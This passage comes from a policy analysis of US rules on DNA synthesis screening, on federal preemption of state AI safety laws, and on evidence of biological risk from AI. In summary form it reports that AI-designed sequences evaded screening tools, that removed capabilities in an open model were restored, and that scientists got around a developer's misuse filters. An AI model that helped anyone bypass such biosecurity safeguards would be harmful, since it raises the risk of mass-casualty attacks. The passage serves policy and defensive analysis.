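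S. 3741 is weaker on two technical points than its supporters might expect. Most screening checks for similarity to known threats, so it may miss a sequence that AI has designed to be different. The bill directs NIST to research tools that predict what a sequence does. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that suppliers would not have to use these tools and that the research has no deadline or authorized funding. The post also objects that the bill's rules for benchtop machines apply only when the machines are sold. The November policy is stricter on these machines because it requires authorization for each job.

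H.R. 10197 is the House counterpart. Its stated purpose is to improve the security of synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", wording not limited to federally funded research. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026), the bill was introduced on 31 August 2026 and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee, with no committee activity listed.

NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to merge them early in the next Congress. It would apply the merged bill to every supplier, reseller and machine manufacturer, including their sales to foreign customers. It would have the Commerce Department write the rules, as S. 3741 does, and give NIST explicit authority to test screeners. This division of work makes sense because NIST has experience in measurement but is not an enforcement agency, and companies might be less willing to share their failures with a standards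 body that also fined them.

A third bill has advanced further in Congress than the other two, but it would not require anyone to screen DNA orders. H.R. 3029, from Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, would have NIST support the development of voluntary standards. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* promotes the bill as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". House leaders brought the bill up under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure for bills with wide support, and it moved to the Senate on 21 July 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025).

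### Why firms that screen want a mandate

The cost of screening helps explain why companies would ask for a law that binds them. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory orders a gene 1,500 nucleotides long at 10 cents a nucleotide, for a total of $150. The automated check costs the supplier $1. One order in 50 also needs an hour of expert review at $100, which adds an average of $2 per order. Screening therefore costs an average of $3, or 2 percent of the price.

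A customer would hardly notice an extra $3 for screening on a $150 order. But if the supplier normally makes a 10 percent profit, or $15, absorbing the $3 takes a fifth of it. A competitor that doesn't screen can keep that money or charge a lower price. When the law requires everyone to screen, suppliers no longer lose business by screening, and all of them can pass the cost on.

The figures are illustrative, and screening would make up more of the price of short strands. The same $3 would be 20 percent of a $15 order. Companies and other respondents told HHS in 2020 that screening had become a much larger share of the cost of short strands, because synthesis kept getting cheaper while expert staff did not. The claim that screening costs little is therefore best supported for gene-length orders.

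Clear rules might also reduce the cost of screening. Hovde and colleagues interviewed suppliers and scientists, nearly all of whom said the biggest expense came from uncertainty about what counted as adequate screening. Suppliers did not know whether they were spending more than their competitors, and scientists could not tell which orders would be flagged or what documents would clear them. Free screening software already exists. Hovde and colleagues also suggest faster approval for laboratories registered to work with select agents, which the government has already vetted.

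They cite a British analysis that found mandatory screening would bring society about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and they expect a broadly similar result in the United States. Most of the uncertainty lies in the benefits, which depend on how likely an attack is and how often screening would stop one. Nobody can measure either directly. Still, the benefits would cover the costs even if they were only 30 percent as large as the British analysis assumed.

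Some policymakers suspect that established suppliers want a mandate in order to keep out newcomers, but Hovde and colleagues think this unlikely. About four companies control much of the bulk market, but economies of scale protect them far more than screening costs do, and dozens of smaller companies compete on difficult or specialized sequences. Mehta and Hopkins take the danger more seriously and recommend public NIST standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that a small supplier can buy screening instead of building its own system. That would help, unless the government approves so few screeners that they can charge what they like.

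### Why there is still no statute

Screening DNA orders seems to face much less opposition than regulating AI models. Congress has still left screening policy to the executive branch, and the history suggests several reasons.

In 2006, scientists disagreed over which sequences were dangerous, and that was a reasonable argument for waiting. It is less convincing now that NIST is to maintain a working list and test the tools that use it. Voluntary screening by the largest suppliers also made legislation less urgent, because the remaining problem involved a minority of orders and companies that few legislators had heard of.

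Each presidential action then gave Congress a reason to wait for the next one. The 2023 bills were pending when Biden's order began the work on a funding condition, and S. 3741 was pending while everyone waited for the overdue replacement. A funding condition is easier to adopt because it needs no votes in Congress, but it solves only the part of the problem that affects universities. The rest has the fewest organized advocates.

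Members of Congress who say they favor "screening" also disagree about whether it should be mandatory. Some want voluntary standards and others want fines, and only the voluntary bill has passed a chamber. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, told a Capitol Hill discussion that Congress should "do this once and do it right", according to NTI's *Congress Must Act to Secure U.S. Biotechnology*. Aiming for a single comprehensive law is sensible when statutes are so hard to amend, but such a law is harder to finish.

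Mehta and Hopkins also blame congressional dysfunction and conflicts over jurisdiction, which can stop even bipartisan bills. Screening bills have gone to the Commerce Committee in the Senate and to two different committees in the House. Cruz and Klobuchar were also occupied with broader AI bills in 2026, which drew attention away from S. 3741. All three pending bills will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them in the lame-duck session.

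### Other routes to a pathogen

Gronvall mainly objects that screening deals with only one way of obtaining a dangerous organism. Scientists have many ways to alter existing DNA without having a supplier make it from scratch, and some pathogens occur in nature. Gronvall considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defenses that would work against any outbreak, natural or deliberate.

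This is a good argument against relying on screening alone, but a weaker one against requiring it. Screening matters most for organisms that an attacker could not easily get in any other way, such as viruses that survive only in secure laboratories or new ones that exist only as designs. Advances in AI might increase the number of such designs. A rule on DNA orders would add much less protection against a pathogen that someone could collect from the environment.

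Skill is also a barrier. Skeptics have argued since at least 2010 that turning ordered DNA into a working pathogen takes practical knowledge that nobody can fully write down. Estimates of how many people have that knowledge are rough. A January 2026 paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation cites Esvelt's figure of about 30,000 people able to assemble a pandemic-capable virus, while the group's summary of S. 3741, from the same month, gives a figure of about 100,000. If the number is small, screening protects against few people today, but it becomes more valuable if AI is reducing the need for expertise.

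Even advocates of screening do not expect it to stop every dangerous order. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They include having more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and having 90 percent of suppliers correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Another aim is to keep it hard to tell which suppliers might let an order through, since an attacker would look for them. The public list in the November policy works against that aim as long as unlisted suppliers can legally sell without screening.

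### Limits on pathogen data

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also support a related proposal that would act earlier, by limiting access to the data used to train biological design tools. It would leave most biological data open and control a small part, such as measurements of which changes make a virus more dangerous. A developer could then publish a useful tool that had never been trained on the most sensitive results.

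Restrictions would work better for new data than for data already published, because officials cannot recall copies that researchers around the world already hold. GenBank, the government's database of published sequences, is open to anyone, and screeners use it to identify what a customer has ordered. Controls would also burden scientists who study dangerous pathogens to make vaccines.

Screening has a similar problem, because a complete list of sequences of concern could guide an attacker. Commenters raised this danger when HHS proposed its 2023 guidance. SecureDNA, a free screening system that grew out of an MIT project, encrypts both the list and the customer's order before comparing them, so neither side has to reveal its data to the other. This works for a yes-or-no check, but a scientist training a model needs much fuller access to the data.

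### State bills

States have begun to consider their own mandates. A 2021 Maryland bill would have required suppliers to obtain state certification or pay up to $1,000 a day, and would have required state-funded institutions to buy only from certified suppliers. Gronvall testified in favor. The Maryland Tech Council, an industry group, argued for federal regulation instead of a "patchwork" of state laws, and the sponsors withdrew the bill before a floor vote.

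California passed a milder law, AB 1963, in 2022. It requires the California State University system to write guidance for buying synthetic DNA from suppliers with safeguards, and asks the University of California to do the same. Like the federal funding condition, the law works through the universities' purchasing. It does not cover private buyers.

Two newer state bills would go further and require screening, according to Mehta and Hopkins. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, introduced A3283A in January 2025, and California assemblymember Marc Berman introduced AB 1864 in February 2026. Suppliers ship across the country, so one that had to screen orders from California or New York might find it easier to screen all its orders than to run two systems.

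The Maryland Tech Council's argument for a single national rule is reasonable because DNA orders cross state lines. Its weakness in 2021 was that no national rule existed, and five years later there is still none for private sales.

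## Whether federal law should override state AI laws

The Maryland Tech Council's call for one national rule on DNA orders is a smaller version of the argument that has delayed federal AI safety bills since 2025. Congress can override, or preempt, state law on most subjects that affect interstate commerce. The FRONTIER Act would have preempted state AI laws, as would the deal discussed in the September 2026 Senate talks.

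Preemption keeps blocking agreement because it is the main thing the two sides have to trade. Many Republicans and AI companies would accept some federal duties if they replaced state ones. Supporters of stricter rules have already won laws in California, New York and Illinois, and those laws stay in force if federal talks fail. To win their support, a federal bill therefore has to be better than the state laws it would remove.

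### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

A federal floor sets a minimum standard and lets states require more, while a federal ceiling sets a standard that states may not exceed. A moratorium blocks state laws without putting a federal rule in their place.

Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and New York required them to do so within 72 hours. If the federal law were a floor, New York could keep its shorter deadline. If it were a ceiling, the 15-day deadline would replace New York's. If Congress instead passed only a moratorium on state AI laws, New York could not enforce its deadline and there would be no federal one, so developers would not have to report.

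Politicians do not always make clear which of these they want. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Charlie Bullock, 2025) observes that advocates of preemption often call it a "federal framework" because voters like federal AI policy much more than they like blocking state AI laws.

### The moratorium and the defense bill

In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium as part of a budget package that the Senate could approve by a simple majority. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and systems, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. States could still have enforced laws that applied to everyone, such as those on fraud. California had not yet enacted SB 53, and New York's governor had not yet signed the RAISE Act, so the moratorium would have made both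 unenforceable from the start.

Senate supporters tried to save the provision by shortening it to five years, linking it to federal broadband money and exempting some children's online safety laws. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. The margin overstates opposition to preemption, since House Republican leaders were trying again within five months.

They next tried to override state AI laws through the annual defense bill. Reports of the plan appeared on 17 November, and President Trump promoted it on social media the next day, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a paper from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The attempt failed in December, weeks before SB 53 was due to take effect. A broad ban would have blocked SB 53, but a narrower one might have spared it, depending on the wording.

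### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. A president generally cannot cancel a state law by order, and this one did not try. It told federal agencies to put pressure on the states by other means:

- The Justice Department would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026.
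- Agencies would look for grants they could withhold from states with such laws, including part of a $42.45 billion broadband program.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a federal transparency standard that would override state ones.

State laws on catastrophic risk therefore stayed in force, but their future was uncertain. A leaked draft of the order had criticized SB 53 by name and dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risks, but the signed version omitted both passages. Bullock concluded that the administration would probably still target SB 53, though this was no longer virtually certain. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. In February, two House Republicans asked the Commerce Department to add that act to its list, according to S&P Global.

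The threat to withhold grants was a poor way to undo these laws, because California and New York are rich enough to give up some broadband money. Smaller conservative states with large rural populations need the money more, so the threat was more likely to discourage new laws there.

The order also called for a legislative proposal, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework that asked it to preempt state AI laws and, as Bloomberg Government reported, to shield developers from lawsuits. The order had exempted child safety laws from the proposed preemption, but not laws on catastrophic risk. If Congress had adopted the order's "minimally burdensome" standard, it could have displaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act without requiring equivalent precautions.

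### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Obernolte and Trahan offered the states' defenders more in return. Their June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would also have created federal duties to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo outside audits. This was a temporary ceiling with substantial federal rules beneath it. (The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, grew out of this draft.)

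Trahan's office said the catastrophic-risk laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards, but state legislatures could not have written stricter ones.

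The federal duties were stronger than the state ones in some ways. A licensed auditor would have checked each large developer every six months, with access to unredacted documents. Under the draft, an event could also count as a critical safety incident without causing actual harm, so a company might have had to report a near miss that it could leave unreported under SB 53. But Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that the draft was unclear about what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate.

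Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought Congress should not pass it as written. The main reason was the breadth of the term "development", which included training a model and deciding before release whether it met safety thresholds. Bullock expected courts to judge a state law by what it does, regardless of its label. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same logic, a state could not avoid the override by banning the sale of models that had not passed a biological safety test.

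The draft would almost certainly have displaced an AI law in Texas and the replacement for Colorado's AI discrimination law. It might also have displaced rules on children's chatbots that companies can follow only by changing how they train a model. Bullock worried most about losing future state laws, because legislatures might respond to new dangers in 2027, 2028 and 2029 with rules that were politically impossible in 2026.

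The FRONTIER Act narrowed the override. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bill would also let the commerce secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases.

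The change made the bill easier to support for people worried about discrimination or children's safety. It did much less for biosecurity, because the bill would still stop states from going further than federal law on catastrophic risk, which includes biological weapons. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation continued to object to the override and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

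### What the courts have decided

The administration's lawsuits have so far produced delays but no ruling on whether states may regulate AI. In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on AI discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. This was the first time the administration had challenged a state AI law in court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

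The same month, xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked for a pause because state legislators might change the law. The US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended the deadlines on 27 April without deciding who was right. Colorado then replaced the law with a narrower one. The administration could reasonably count this as a success, although the law had many other critics.

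The department also supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on tools that create fake nude images of people, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On 4 September, a judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional, and xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

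Neither case offers much evidence about laws on catastrophic risk. In Colorado, the government argued in part that the law allowed unequal treatment by exempting AI used to increase diversity, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. SB 53 has no comparable exemption.

A challenge to SB 53 would more likely rely on the "dormant" commerce clause, which limits state interference with interstate trade even when Congress has not acted. Andreessen Horowitz argues that some state AI laws fail a test the Supreme Court set out in 1970, because they burden that trade far more than they benefit the state's residents. In 2023, however, the court upheld a California law on pork and said that state laws generally survive such challenges unless they deliberately favor local businesses. The catastrophic-risk laws treat developers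 alike wherever they are based. Bullock therefore expects them to survive, since a judge who struck one down would have to overrule a legislature's judgment about how much safety the law would bring.

### Whether the patchwork exists

The attorney general's memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026), which created the task force, quotes Trump's complaint about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that especially burdens startups. *Federal vs. State AI Law Showdown*, a blog post by the company Introl, counts more than 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025 and 38 states that passed at least one. But most bills fail, and a law on political deepfakes or hiring software places no duty on a company that tests whether its model can help with pathogens.

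People in these debates cite only California, New York and Illinois as having laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Much of the laws' language is nearly identical. They define a frontier model by the same amount of computing and require large developers to publish similar safety frameworks. The Future of Privacy Forum identifies several differences, but a company could comply with all three laws by following the strictest rule on each.

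| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | How to satisfy all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | Report to each state by the earliest deadline |
| File ownership details with the state | No | Yes | Yes | File in two states |
| Hire an outside auditor | No | No | Yes | Commission one audit |
| Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns | Yes | No | Yes | Offer it to all staff |

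None of these duties requires something that another state forbids. The burden is duplicated paperwork and the chance that three regulators will interpret the same words differently. That is a nuisance for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Most of the duties begin at that level, which few startups come near.

The patchwork claim is therefore weak for catastrophic risk under current law. It could become stronger if, for example, one state required a company to publish the full results of a biological test and another required it to keep them secret. So far, state laws have become more alike. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled industry practice became law.

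### The better arguments on each side

A stronger case for federal law is that states can do less than the federal government. Illinois requires audits, but developers choose and pay their auditors, and the law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Bullock argues that a federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and police conflicts of interest much better than a state could. California's SB 53 has a similar weakness, since xAI complies with it by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. The federal government also holds the classified knowledge that a serious test for biological weapons risks may need.

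This is a good argument for a federal standard, but it does not show that states must stop regulating. A federal agency could license auditors while New York kept its 72-hour deadline. Supporters of preemption reply that a model is the same product in every state, so the strictest legislature would in effect set the rule for the whole country, and voters elsewhere would have no say. The reply is fair, although state rules on other products often have the same effect.

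Defenders of state power point out that every binding American law on catastrophic AI risk has come from a state, not Congress. California tried a strict bill before settling on a milder one that New York and Illinois could adapt. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn a floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling".

A ceiling is most dangerous when the federal standard is weak or nobody enforces it. In July 2026, Bullock doubted that the Commerce Department would make AI safety a priority, because its secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. An expiry date would let states legislate again after three years, but by then companies would be used to a single rule and would lobby Congress to extend the ceiling.

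### Why Republicans disagree

Republicans who favor preemption, including Cruz and Obernolte, emphasize innovation and national markets. Other Republicans distrust technology companies or want to protect their states' power to govern. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican in the House, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

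Republican states have their own AI laws to protect. The June draft would have overridden a Texas law that bans, among other things, developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Idaho has passed a law on chatbot safety. A conservative can dislike Colorado's discrimination law and still object to a clause that would also override the Texas and Idaho laws. This is why sponsors keep adding exemptions for child safety. Laws on catastrophic risk have fewer supporters, so negotiators have found them easier to give up.

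### A narrower trade

Democratic control of Congress from January 2027 makes a federal floor a more likely starting point. Cantwell, the likely next chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes a weak federal override. A floor would leave the California, New York and Illinois laws in force and let those states strengthen them. But it would offer little to the Republicans whose votes a bill would need, because companies would have to follow federal rules as well as state ones.

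Congress could instead override state law only where federal law imposes a duty on the same subject. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock thinks replacing state rules on audits, disclosure and incidents with stronger federal ones would be a very reasonable compromise, and that most AI safety advocates would support it or at least not oppose it.

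For biological risk, Congress could require federal laboratories to test the most capable models and stop states from imposing their own tests of the same abilities. States could keep their deadlines for reporting incidents, whistleblower protections and negligence lawsuits. Companies would avoid the most expensive duplication. Congress could also have the states' authority return automatically if the federal government failed to run the tests.

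## How strong the evidence of biological risk from AI is

A federal testing requirement is worth negotiating only if AI noticeably increases the danger of a biological attack. The evidence on that is mixed, so a member of Congress can cite respectable research for acting at once or for waiting. The best models outscore virologists on written questions about laboratory work. But in the largest trial held in a real laboratory, novices with AI finished a demanding set of tasks no more often than novices without it.

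### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

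The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) did so, a difference so small that it could easily be due to chance.

The researchers had expected far more people to succeed, about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group. Only nine people did, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

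Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8 percent of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is only a best guess.

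The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied the equipment and materials and simplified some of the work. It was harder in others, because participants could not ask anyone for advice and had only four hours of training in using AI. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

### Written tests and attack plans

Models do much better when the task is to answer questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a research review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that the leading model scored 43.8 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems that arise in specialized laboratory work. Virologists answering questions in their own fields scored 22.1 percent. The review also describes a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times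 as accurate as novices with only the internet.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, on three tasks that combined biology and programming. Every agent tested beat the median human expert on these tasks.

Several developers and research groups have tested whether AI helps people plan an attack, a task somewhere between answering questions and working in a laboratory. They asked people to write plans with and without AI, and had experts grade the results. Chan and colleagues summarize two early trials, by OpenAI and the research organization RAND. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials*, a July 2025 comparison of seven developers, credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. Amazon has since published one with the firm Nemesys Insights. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation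 in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial alongside earlier results.

| Trial | Who wrote the plans | Alternative to AI | Result for biological plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with GPT-4 | 100 participants | Internet | Slight gain in accuracy, not statistically significant |
| RAND, with models from summer 2023 | 15 teams playing attackers | Internet | No significant difference in how workable the plans were |
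| Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4 | Groups of 8 to 10 people | Internet | Scores 2.53 times as high with AI |
| Amazon, with a model before release | Non-experts with some college biology | Internet search | No confirmed material uplift (only radiological plans showed it) |

The results are hard to compare because each group defined a novice, a plan and a meaningful gain differently. Anthropic's result is the most striking, but its groups were small and had at most two days. Amazon's design was more careful, because graders did not know which plans had involved AI and the researchers separated help in writing a plan from help in improving an existing one. A high grade still shows only that experts found the written plan convincing.

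Results also depend on the baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared novices using Reflection's new model, Beam, with novices using Kimi K3, an existing model. This shows how much more Beam helps novices than Kimi K3 does, but not how much it helps them beyond textbooks and search engines.

### Evidence from design tools

The trials described above tested only chatbots. The evidence on biological design tools comes from what scientists have built with them. Researchers used the Evo family of models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked. But Chan and colleagues found no published study in which researchers used AI to design a new human pathogen and showed in the laboratory that it worked. A dangerous pathogen would need several difficult traits at once, such as spreading between people and evading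 immunity, and a new sequence may have none of them.

AI-designed sequences have evaded some of the tools that screen DNA orders, and developers then updated those tools. This is evidence that AI can weaken a safeguard and that defenders can repair it if they find the gap first.

Safeguards within the design tools have also proved fragile. The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data, but other researchers later restored part of the ability this had removed. The restored ability was modest, but the result weakens the claim that a developer can make an open-weight tool permanently safe by choosing its data carefully.

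### Developers' risk thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons, as Anthropic explained when it released Claude Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic has judged all of its recent top models to be at CB-1 and below CB-2, but it has become less sure that they are below CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" in the case of Mythos 5, and thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 put that model below CB-2 too, because it still had several weaknesses that limit its ability to stand in for scarce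 experts.

Tests of Mythos 5.2 in November show why the strength of the evidence is hard to judge. Teams of experts used the model to write research reports in two scenarios, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analyzing data, but poor at identifying which ideas were new and which details mattered.

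Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these results and agrees that the model falls short of CB-2. But he wants Anthropic to state what score would have crossed the threshold, and he doubts that this kind of testing would predict a sudden jump in ability. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, points out that Anthropic depends on tests that need a lot of human work. Such tests are hard to repeat for every model release.

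A CB-1 rating is also partly a precaution. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to make a weapon, so the company assumes they might and adds safeguards. That is sensible under uncertainty, but the rating does not prove that a novice has made a weapon this way or could. Anthropic is also not a neutral judge, because a high rating makes its models harder to sell but supports its case for regulation.

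### How the results fit together

Most of the apparent conflict between the studies arises because they tested different things. Claude Opus 4 is the clearest example. In Anthropic's trial, people who used it wrote much better plans. Hong and colleagues' novices could also use it, among other models, but they were no more likely than the internet group to complete the core tasks. The participants and tasks differed, but the contrast is what one would expect if AI gives people knowledge more readily than skill.

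Novices also have trouble using good answers. Experts write the questions in most biology tests in precise technical terms, and they can recognize a wrong reply. In the laboratory trial, the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants with AI ordered their first materials sooner than those without it, but they were no more likely to order the right ones.

Someone with a little training might benefit more. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university biology can ask more precise questions and check the answers, while specialists mostly gain speed and breadth. A state program already has experts, so it might gain relatively little, but a small improvement to a capable program could matter more than a large improvement in a beginner's abilities. Hong and colleagues' result therefore does not show whether AI would help a group that includes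 one trained biologist, which may be the more dangerous case.

Timing explains some of the rest. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, its results came out in February 2026, and developers have released several generations of models since the trial ended. Automation could also reduce the need for manual skill. Liu and colleagues ran programs written by an OpenAI model on a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA correctly in three experiments. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that the hands-on barriers were always overstated and that current models can accurately guide a user through recreating poliovirus. Only another laboratory trial could test whether a novice can follow such guidance successfully.

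### Working scientists who bypassed safeguards

Trials measure what people could do with a model, but there is much less evidence of what people actually try, because only the developers can see these attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five biological cases and states that, to the company's knowledge, no private company had previously published such evidence.

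All five cases involved working scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models, and some of the scientists obscured the purpose of their research. Two involved work that could make a virus more dangerous, and two involved toxins, which also have medical uses. Anthropic banned the accounts but added, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

The scientists received varying amounts of help. In one case, the safeguards limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical assistance. In another, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The two toxin projects went largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed its filter to keep novices away from known weapons, and these researchers were specialists working on new compounds.

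Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company does not regard the cases as evidence that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat, but they do show that capable people want these models enough to evade controls. Because the cases also show that a filter aimed at novices can miss experts, Anthropic now favors checking who its users are. Outsiders cannot verify much of this because the company, with good reason, withheld the countries, institutions and pathogens.

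### How each side presents the evidence to Congress

Supporters of new rules emphasize what models know and how quickly they improve. The written test results are consistent with the warning in the June open letter on DNA screening that knowledge barriers are eroding. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* justifies strict limits on the company's own product by citing the 2026 threat assessment, in which US intelligence agencies judged that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs. That judgment answers the objection that nobody wants AI's help with such weapons, but it is not evidence that AI has helped those programs.

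Opponents of binding law emphasize what people have failed to do with AI. The laboratory trial is the best available support for Andreessen Horowitz's request that Congress focus on marginal risk, because it compared AI directly with the internet. But the trial tested models from the middle of 2025, so a senator who cites it in December 2026 is relying on evidence about models that are roughly 18 months old.

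The Congressional Research Service's November brief presents both readings of the evidence and lists bills that would respond to them differently. S. 3952 would have NIST set standards and develop evaluation tools for AI, and it includes a proposal to guard against AI's unintended use in chemical and biological threats. S. 4363 concerns the next biodefense threat assessment, which would cover the risks of engineering biology. An assessment would suit members who want better evidence first, but it would not by itself require developers to take precautions.

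### A small chance of a very large loss

Legislators do not need to be sure that AI adds much risk before they act, because even a small added chance of a pandemic could be worth paying to avoid. A simple formula for the yearly benefit of a rule is:

benefit = p × (m − 1) × L × e

Here p is the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack without AI, m is the number by which AI multiplies that chance, L is the loss from an attack, and e is the share of the added risk that the rule removes.

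Suppose that without AI, the chance of a biological attack that kills a million people is 1 in 10,000 a year. At $10 million per death, the attack would cost $10 trillion. If AI makes it 1.4 times as likely, expected losses rise by $400 million a year. A rule that removed a quarter of that added risk would save an expected $100 million a year, so it would be worth having if it cost $50 million a year.

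| Yearly chance without AI | AI multiplies it by | Added expected loss per year | Saved by the rule per year | Worth $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0 | $0 | $0 | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 | $400 million | $100 million | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.6 | $1.6 billion | $400 million | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 | $40 million | $10 million | No |

Only the multipliers 1.4 and 2.6 come from research; the other numbers are invented. Hong and colleagues estimated the multipliers for a typical laboratory task, not for an attack, which has many steps. If AI helps with several steps, the effects could multiply, but a single step that AI does not make easier could still stop nearly everyone. The table shows how the decision can change even when the possible loss stays the same.

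Skeptics are right to distrust an argument for regulation that rests only on the size of the possible loss. If an advocate can assume a loss of any size, any chance above zero will justify any rule. The argument is useful only when evidence limits its other terms, such as the probability of the loss. The same uncertainty also undermines confident claims that AI adds no risk, which need evidence too.

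### What each side disputes, and what could persuade it

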